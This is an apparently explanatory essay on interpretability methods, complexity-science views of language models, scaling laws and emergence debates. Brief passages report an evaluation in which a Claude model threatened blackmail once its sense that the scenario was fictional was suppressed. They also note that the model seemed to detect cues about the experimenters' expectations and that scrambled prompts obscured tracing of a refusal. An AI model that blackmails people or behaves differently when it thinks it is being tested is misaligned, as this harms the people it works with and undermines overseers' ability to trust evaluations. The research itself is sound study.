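The directions that training produces have no names, so researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They can then test the label by intervening on the feature. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its highest observed value and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

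Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that sparse autoencoders only seem free of theory. Anyone who uses one assumes that each feature is a direction and that few features are active at once. Anyone who uses a design that discards weak features also assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important. These may be good assumptions, but training produces a dictionary of features whether or not they are true.

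### Attribution graphs

A dictionary of features lists a model's parts, but explaining an answer also requires knowing how those parts affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drawing these effects as a graph, one prompt at a time.

The method starts with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder reads the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active features, so it can stand in for the layer. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If y_ℓ is the true output of layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction, training minimises:

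L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i, W_i contains the weights through which the feature adds to the outputs, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty hardly grows once a feature is clearly active.

The replacement model keeps the original's attention layers but uses the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward layers. It is a rough copy. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so this test was harder than ordinary text.

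To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy. At each layer and token, they calculate the transcoder's error and add it back as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the vectors, holding both at their values from the original run. The corrected copy produces exactly the same output as the original, but only because these corrections force it to. The error nodes contain whatever the features missed, and nobody can interpret them.

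After this freezing, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product, and a feature's total input is a sum:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

A source s with activation a_s = 4 and a connection of w = 0.5 contributes 2 to its target t, and h_t is the sum of all such contributions. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes those with little effect on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

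A good deal of error remains. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues give as representative, about 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt through features alone, and error nodes accounted for the rest. To check the graphs, they also switched features off in the original model. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off.

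A stricter test was to make the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Two models can give the same output for a prompt and still compute it differently, so Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model.

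### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their introductory example is the capital-city question Amodei described, and the graph contained the intermediate "Texas" step he reported.

They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

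The best evidence came from swapping features between prompts. The researchers found California features in place of the Texas ones when they used the Oakland version of the prompt. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This fits both of Craver's conditions, since the features changed with the question and the answer changed when the researchers altered the features. It also counts against the idea that the model had only memorised the answer.

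Memorisation may still play a part. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model seems to use a shortcut together with the two-step route. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, although a transcoder feature never goes below zero by itself. The swap therefore shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but it's weaker evidence about how much they normally contribute.

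In another case, the researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to improvise and settle on a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Such interventions worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan ahead or the transcoder lacked the right features.

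These cases are the successes of Lindsey and colleagues, who estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, which made it harder to adjust the story to fit the results. But they chose the cases, which they call existence proofs, so the cases show that a commercial model contains some mechanisms people can describe but not how common those mechanisms are.

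### Reading words the model doesn't write

A more recent method takes less compute but gives a less detailed picture. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) read a vector from the middle of a model as a list of words.

An older technique, the logit lens, does this by skipping the remaining layers. It takes a token's vector from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary. This works fairly well near the end of the model but poorly earlier, because the layers in between also change how the vectors represent things. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with a Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the final vector changes when someone makes a tiny change to each entry of the earlier one. Their Jacobian lens uses an average:

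J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, W_U is the table that produces the scores, and norm rescales the vector. The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token t in them, and every token t′ from t onward. If J_ℓ left the vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts separates a vector's usual effect from its effect in one sentence. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a "spider" vector makes the model more likely to answer "8", but across many texts it should mostly make the word "spider" more likely. The lens therefore lists words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, whether or not it is about to produce them.

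For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the vector's "spider" and "ant" components and left the rest of it unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated the swap on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The new correct answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the "ant" direction had worked only because it already contained a bit of "6", they also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

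Single examples make the results look cleaner than they are. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China", after which the model gave the right capital, language, continent and currency for China. In the paper's larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

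The most useful experiment for judging these methods used passages in Spanish. The lens listed "Spanish" whether researchers asked the model to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the lens can find information that the model doesn't use for the task at hand, and researchers can only discover this by intervening.

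Gurnee and colleagues think the words on these lists act as a shared workspace for reasoning. They borrow the idea from global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes available to many processes in the brain, but take no position on whether models have experiences. The vectors behind the words account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, so the lens leaves most of the model's activity undescribed.

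Anthropic's researchers also applied the lens to the blackmail test, whose results Salvaggio attributed to storytelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in that scenario, and the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" as the model processed the emails. When the researchers suppressed the vectors for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Salvaggio was apparently right that the staging matters, but treating the scenario as fiction seems to have prevented blackmail in this model.

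Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude without its weights. But Anthropic has published code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### Why researchers compare this to biology

Josh Batson, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that this work is "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike maths or physics, as Futurism reported. Part of the reason is how the models are produced. Lindsey and colleagues note that evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate organisms, and they think simple training algorithms similarly produce intricate mechanisms.

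The comparison with biology also supports describing models before there is a theory of how they work. Biologists described cells long before they had such a theory, often with the help of better microscopes. Lindsey and colleagues see their tools as a kind of microscope, and they defend detailed case studies by arguing that the field doesn't yet know the right concepts. They sometimes find arrangements that biologists have already named. In the Dallas example, the Texas features promote "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin", an arrangement common in living systems that biologists call a coherent feedforward loop.

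They warn against taking the parallel between features and cells too literally, because a cell is well defined and a feature isn't yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because its practitioners use a naturalist's methods on an exactly known mathematical object. Having such an object is a reason to hope for a science more like physics. *Interpretability through two lenses* describes the messy features and circuits as fascinating but calls for more recognition of other approaches.

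### What the practitioners say is missing

Attribution graphs don't explain why attention picks out one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It omits the interesting part, which is why attention picked out that word. In simpler models, the reason is that the word followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, without explaining how the model picked out 1945. Older methods had already explained the Aunt Sally pattern in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that attribution graphs could count as a step backwards here.

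Error nodes can also hide the computation under study. When the researchers asked for malicious software in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. This is a problem for using the method in safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

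Inactive features can also matter to an explanation, but the graph shows only active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model makes something up, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They worked around this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. That works when someone already suspects which features are missing, but there are tens of millions of candidates.

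The Jacobian lens has different gaps. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden text meant to hijack a model) comes out as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks will depend on the words the lens lists.

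Lindsey and colleagues say that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed a problem. Finding a problem is more informative, provided that an intervention confirms it. Even a good graph takes a trained person an hour or two to understand, and it explains only one response to one prompt.

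Better tools might fix many of these problems, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a limit in how the field is defined. Mechanistic interpretability explains models, while people mostly deal with systems built around those models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare groups of AI agents to a flock of birds, whose movements may be hard to explain even if you understand each bird.

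## The view that they should be studied as complex systems

Flocks of birds are a standard example in complexity science, the study of how many interacting parts produce the behaviour of a whole. Simulated birds form a flock if each one keeps a small distance from its neighbours, flies in roughly their direction, and stays close to the group, even though none of these rules is about flocks. Someone can then predict where the flock will be in a few seconds from its position, speed and direction, ignoring the individual birds.

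Some researchers want to study language models as complex systems. They doubt that understanding all of a model's parts would be enough to understand the whole, so they look for a few summary variables that predict what the whole does. This approach draws heavily on the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972). Anderson accepted that everything in nature obeys a few fundamental laws, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could therefore work out everything else, because large collections of particles have properties that require new concepts. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of diamond and graphite. Both consist only of carbon atoms, but diamond is hard and transparent while graphite is soft and black.

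*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* applies similar reasoning to neural networks. It argues that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, because billions of weights affect one another in nonlinear ways. The paper proposes a "learning mechanics" that would describe training through coarse statistics. This field would relate to mechanistic interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology.

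### Starting with behaviour

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, ask what researchers would do if a company released a "Newformer", an imaginary model that has no attention layers but beats every transformer on most benchmarks. Nobody can afford to retrain it, and smaller versions don't behave in the same interesting ways. Methods that rely on reading attention patterns wouldn't work on it. Something similar but milder happened when transformers replaced recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. Many tools for studying recurrent networks no longer applied, and nobody had yet explained how those networks worked.

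Holtzman and colleagues would start by studying what the Newformer does. Their main example is copying. Researchers noticed that transformers could repeat names and phrases from their input, although nobody had designed them to. Others then traced this ability to induction heads, components of attention layers that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In small models, these heads complete "Aunt" with "Sally". Benchmarks are a poor way to make such discoveries, because they test only what somebody already thought of. People learned by reading GPT-2's output that it would summarise an article followed by "TL;DR".

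On their definition, a behaviour is a rule B that takes an input and predicts some feature of the output. They measure how much it explains by the mutual information:

I(output; B) = H(output) − H(output | B)

H is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify the output. Suppose people write to a chatbot in four languages equally often, and it always answers in the language of the question. A rule that predicts the language of the answer saves log₂ 4 = 2 bits per answer. Specifying a whole answer may take hundreds of bits, so the rule explains only a little, but it fits in one sentence. Holtzman and colleagues want rules that make this sum small:

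|C(B)| + α · H(output | B)

Here |C(B)| is the length of the rule's description, and α sets the weight of predictive power relative to brevity. Without the first term, the best rule for a model with no randomness would be the model itself, which predicts its own output perfectly but explains nothing. This defines what to look for, but finding short rules that predict a lot is the hard part.

They call generative models the easiest complex system to study, since researchers can save, repeat and alter every step. They also say there are no observer effects, because a model can't respond differently to the same input depending on why someone typed it. This is true, but they warn that the input itself can contain clues about the experimenter's expectations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have picked up on such clues in the blackmail test.

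### When a summary has a law of its own

Scientists call it coarse-graining when they replace many detailed variables with a few summary ones. Let x be all the details of a system, f the rule that takes it to its next state, and g the summary. The summary has a law of its own if there is some function F such that, for every x:

g(f(x)) = F(g(x))

In other words, the next value of the summary depends on the details only through its present value. Any two states with the same summary now must also have the same summary one step later:

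g(x) = g(x′) ⇒ g(f(x)) = g(f(x′))

For a simple case, let x be a whole number, let f square it, and let g keep only the last digit. The square of any number ending in 2 ends in 4, as with 12 and 52, whose squares are 144 and 2,704. Every other last digit also determines the last digit of the square, so someone who knows only the last digit of x can predict the last digit after any number of squarings. The first digit is also a one-digit summary, but it doesn't allow such predictions. Both 12 and 19 begin with 1, but their squares, 144 and 361, begin with different digits.

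Two kinds of summary meet the condition trivially. One keeps every detail, and the other gives the same value for every state. A useful summary therefore also has to be short and has to say something worth knowing. In practice most higher-level laws are approximate, like the one for room temperatures in Simon's nearly decomposable building. Others involve chance, in which case the summary has to fix the probabilities of what comes next:

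P(next summary | x) = P(next summary | g(x))

Philosophers describe this by saying that the summary screens off the details.

A language model goes through two processes that might have such laws. During training, x is the weights and f applies one update. During use, x is the text so far and f adds a token. Researchers can also ask whether all finished models with the same summary have the same abilities, a question that involves no steps.

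The clearest success comes from idealised networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so the output depends on how many neurons have each set of weights, not on which ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes how, as the number of neurons in a layer approaches infinity, theorists can describe the neurons collectively without tracking each one. The paper compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which assumes infinitely many particles but works for real gases. The results depend heavily on how the weights are scaled as the layer widens. If the starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the network's internal representations barely change during training, so it learns no new features. If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead, the network does learn features. Transformers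 are harder to treat this way because they can be enlarged in several ways, including by adding attention heads or making each head larger, and theorists are still working out how these limits interact.

### Two meanings of emergence

In much writing on language models, an emergent ability is one that appears suddenly as models get larger. Complexity scientists use "emergent" for higher-level properties that a few summary variables can describe without the lower-level details. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that the field should adopt the complexity scientists' meaning, and that sudden improvement has little to do with emergence. Fluids have emergent properties such as pressure even when nothing about them changes abruptly. Conversely, a program may start working only when someone adds the last line, but its success isn't emergent for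 that reason.

They say that the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind leads to a new organisation with a shorter description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as at a phase transition.
3. Compression: the system itself uses a compressed representation to work better.
4. Novel bases: it develops an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
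5. Generalisation: what it acquires on one task helps it with others.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complexity. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and economies, much of the structure comes from a complex environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems, because training adjusts every weight individually to fit a vast amount of human writing. A surprising ability might therefore just reflect what was in the text. Krakauer and colleagues don't think this rules out emergence, since they accept flocking and the response patterns of visual neurons as examples of it. But they think that behaviour alone can't establish emergence in a language model, and that researchers need to find the summary variables inside the network.

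The board game Othello illustrates what Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. Let x be the list of moves so far and g(x) the position on the board together with whose turn it is. Two lists of moves with the same g(x) have the same legal continuations, so g meets the formal condition once the next move is given. A network that predicts legal moves could need much less computation if it tracked the board. Researchers who trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves found an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible but unproven case of emergence through compression. They consider the evidence weak that the representation causes the network's predictions, and another study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics".

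They are more sceptical about intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. A calculator has many efficient procedures but can't draw an analogy between them. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who remark that even simple responses seem to require an enormous causal graph. Their remark is only weak evidence against a short description, as the glass of water example shows.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite position. He compares neural networks to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules. Sometimes the only way to find out what a cellular automaton will do is to run it. Neural networks are also sensitive to small changes. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have as much effect as choosing new values for all of them.

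The two sides mean almost opposite things by "emergence". Havlík argues that there is no shortcut for predicting the whole from its parts, while Krakauer and colleagues require a summary of the whole that obeys some law and so provides a shortcut. A system could easily fit Havlík's description but not theirs, if nobody could predict it except by simulation and no such summary existed. McKenzie defines emergence as having a property that the parts lack, and notes that nobody has established that either unpredictability or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for it.

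### Scaling laws

Two training runs that start almost identically can end with very different weights, but their average error on ordinary text is usually close. This is what makes scaling laws possible. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, written here with more familiar letters:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit all five constants to experiments. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the term A / N^α.

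Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the formula gives:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

If both exponents are 0.3, ten times the computing power cuts the avoidable loss by about 29%.

Scaling laws are the most successful coarse-graining of real language models so far. They replace billions of weights with two numbers, the number of weights and the amount of training data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists them with the laws of Boyle and Hooke as simple empirical laws. But the two numbers are enough only if other things stay the same. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same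 rate, which meant that developers had trained many early models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count the weights and set the learning rate, which determines how far each update changes the weights.

Lourie and colleagues found that these settings, called hyperparameters, matter more than anything else for finding a scaling law in small models. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. So the formula describes the best model that someone could train at each size, and an ordinary attempt may perform much worse.

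Settings also mattered less in larger models. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. This is encouraging, because a law describing the whole system requires that the details stop mattering. But their largest model was about 260 times smaller than the largest Llama 2, and they warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

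### From loss to abilities

A scaling law predicts loss, which is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0 because it learns to predict them all with certainty. This would lower its average loss by only 0.0005, so someone looking at the loss curve could miss that the model had learned arithmetic.

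It would still be very useful if models with the same loss had the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that this is true when the models have the same training data, even if their sizes, settings, architectures or tokenizers differ. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence, perplexity being another way of expressing loss. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise found that pretraining data was the most important factor in how loss on one set of text relates to loss on another. Loss therefore seems to screen off a model's size and design, but not its training data.

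The correspondence doesn't tell anyone which abilities go with a loss that no model has reached yet. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this using results that another group had collected on 46 tasks. They asked whether performance y followed a simple function of perplexity x:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy, or suddenly improved. Even comparing two training datasets was difficult, because on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one dataset looked better when the researchers measured perplexity on web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code.

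The results also varied between laboratories. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance went up and down with scale in one group's experiments and improved smoothly in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

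The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general estimate of how predictable abilities are. A task that doesn't fit this formula might also fit another. Some forecasts succeed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes work in which performance on two large collections of tasks followed a predictable S-shaped curve. So the view has some support here, but predictability has to be checked for each task.

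### Sudden changes during training

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI described a network that first memorised its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, its accuracy on new examples suddenly began to rise, eventually approaching 100%. They called this grokking. Havlík treats such changes as phase transitions from memorisation to understanding. He cites a 2025 study that reported grokking during the pretraining of a large language model, occurring at different times for different subjects.

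In grokking, a network's loss on its training examples stays very low while its accuracy on new ones goes from poor to excellent. Training loss, one candidate summary of the network, is therefore not enough to predict what the network can do.

Researchers have also looked for a summary that would show such changes as they happen. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights can give the same result. Take the trained weights w\*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε higher. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), when ε is small the volume behaves like this:

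V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that is 1 in the simplest cases. If a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the settings with a loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the volume tenfold for w², but only about threefold for w⁴, because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum. A lower LLC means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, which theorists interpret as a simpler model. If all 70 billion weights of Llama 2 affected the loss independently, as in the w² case, λ would be 35 billion, and each weight that had no effect on the loss would lower λ by 1/2.

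Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a transformer. Instead, a program takes random steps around w\*, favouring settings with low loss and staying fairly close. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate:

λ̂ = nβ · (average L(w) − L(w\*))

Here n is the number of samples and β controls how strongly the program avoids higher losses. Researchers also have to choose how far the program may wander. It will miss part of the valley if they keep it too close, and it may end up in the next valley if they let it go too far.

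*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the LLC stays the same under a smooth change of the coordinates used to describe the weights. Any good summary should have this property, since the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. The LLC also seems to track real changes in a model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers estimated the LLC throughout a transformer's training. Changes in the LLC divided training into stages, many of which coincided with recognisable changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour.

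But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly matched these changes to known events after training had finished, and that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. Another difficulty is that the theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the loss, and a model partway through training usually isn't at one. The LLC summarises billions of weights in one number, but no known F gives its next value from its present one.

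### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts one of their examples, a test of modular arithmetic (finding remainders after division). Models seemed unable to do it until training used about 10²² operations, when accuracy suddenly began to rise. Krakauer and colleagues repeat another example, in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

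Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that such jumps could come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability q, and its errors are independent:

P(whole answer right) = q¹⁰

If q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. If q is 0.5, the share is only 0.1%, and the model will probably score zero on a 200-question test. The model could therefore improve steadily from 0.5 to 0.95 while its score stayed near zero for much of that time and then rose sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the underlying loss or token probabilities can change smoothly even when scores based on exact answers jump.

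The same reasoning applies to the three-digit additions. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, accuracy per digit is the cube root of the reported score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The difference in size is also much greater between the largest and middle models than between the middle and smallest. For each doubling in size, whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points between the first two models and about 19 between the last two. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 points and then 13, so on these assumptions the improvement did not accelerate.

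The assumptions are doubtful, however. A model that fails to carry may get several digits wrong together. In the ten-token example, if errors always occurred together, a per-token accuracy of 0.8 would give 80% correct answers instead of 11%, and changing the score would barely change the curve. The calculation also starts from an improvement in q and does not explain it. And people often need the whole answer to be right, as with the account number for a bank transfer.

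Havlík objects that the model acquired the ability regardless of how it is scored. This is true, but it doesn't answer Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the acquisition might have been predictable. A better objection is that some jumps remain under continuous scores.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of such capabilities. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating this at different model sizes from hundreds of random starting points, or seeds. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer numbers and models that hadn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. For example, if that share goes from 30% to 50% to 70% across three sizes, and a success scores 90% while a failure scores zero, the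 average score rises from 27% to 45% to 63%. But someone who trains only one model at each size might see scores of 0%, 0% and 90%.

To check whether the clusters came from the scoring, Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in an answer, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters. There was also a real threshold, since successful models first appeared abruptly at three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Both sides were therefore partly right on this task. Individual models either learned the skill or didn't, as Wei and colleagues might expect, but the probability of learning it changed smoothly.

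Repeating the full training of a language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored nearly zero. At 10%, some still did, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Copies of a model three times as large all scored around 25% or higher.

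This is weaker evidence about large models than the additions are about small ones. The copies that scored zero had mostly failed to learn the answer format, so their scores are little evidence of what they knew. Resetting two parts of a trained model may also not produce the same variation as training it again from scratch. But the experiments show why one model per size isn't enough to distinguish a sudden change from a lucky seed. If the same pattern holds for the largest models, size will determine only the probability that a model has an ability, and forecasts will have to be stated as probabilities.

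A smooth curve can also mislead. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average loss can still fall smoothly.

### Whether the physics is more than a metaphor

Critics often complain that researchers borrow the vocabulary of complexity science without its methods. Havlík himself notes that researchers often use "phase transition", "breakthrough" and "emergence" interchangeably. In physics, a phase transition usually involves a control variable, such as temperature, and a measure of order, such as how strongly iron is magnetised. Near the transition, the measure of order follows a definite mathematical law. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the "scale" of a language model isn't a single variable like temperature, since it refers to a vast body of text, billions of interdependent weights, or both. A chart of test scores doesn't provide a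 measure of order either, and its steepest part may depend on how the tests are scored.

They give an example of how such borrowing goes wrong. As some networks grow, their error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. Some researchers took this pattern, called double descent, as a sign of emergence, but ordinary linear regression can show it too. Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In an image-recognition network, the peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights, from one that falls off exponentially to one with no typical scale. This at least connects performance with a change inside the network, though it isn't evidence about language models.

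The complaint seems to be a fair criticism of Havlík's argument. He concludes that language models follow universal principles of emergence, but he doesn't identify any summary variables that obey them. He also says that nobody could, even in principle, use a detailed description of a network's neurons to deduce how it generalises. The Dallas experiments show that researchers can sometimes use a description of a model's parts to predict how changing one of them will affect the model's output. This doesn't refute Havlík's claim, but it does mean the claim needs more support than a comparison with cellular automata.

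This criticism is less fair to scaling laws, which make numerical predictions that can fail, or to the theory of very wide networks, where the mathematics lets theorists ignore individual neurons. But researchers can't use either to work out why Llama answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, or which prompts would produce that answer again. For that, they need either the kind of short behavioural rule that Holtzman and colleagues propose to collect, or a summary of what happens while a model is answering, which nobody has found in general.

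## The view that behaviour is the best evidence

Holtzman and colleagues collect a model's behaviours in the hope of explaining the model. Other researchers think behaviour is the main thing to know about a model because it is what helps or harms people. On this view, anyone deciding whether a chatbot should answer medical questions ought to look mainly at the answers it gives, and a full account of its circuits would matter only if it helped them predict those answers better.

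### Learning from animal research

Biologists have learned a lot about animals without dissecting them. In the 1910s Karl von Frisch trained honeybees to find sugar water on a blue card, then put out a blue card with no sugar among cards in many shades of grey. The bees still flew to the blue one. Bees that saw only brightness would have confused it with one of the greys, so without examining an eye or a brain, von Frisch could conclude that bees see colour.

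Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, called for a similar science of AI systems. They complained that the people who study these systems are mostly their builders, who tend to check whether a system does its intended job and rarely have training in behavioural experiments. Behavioural scientists might instead ask whether the pricing algorithms of rival firms collude, or whether a news-ranking algorithm creates filter bubbles. Inspecting a single program can't answer these questions, because they are about how programs interact with people and with each other.

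The programme doesn't rule out looking inside. It borrows four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize with von Frisch. Applied to a chatbot that apologises too much, they would be:

- Mechanism: what in the prompt and the model triggers an apology?
- Development: which part of training produced the habit?
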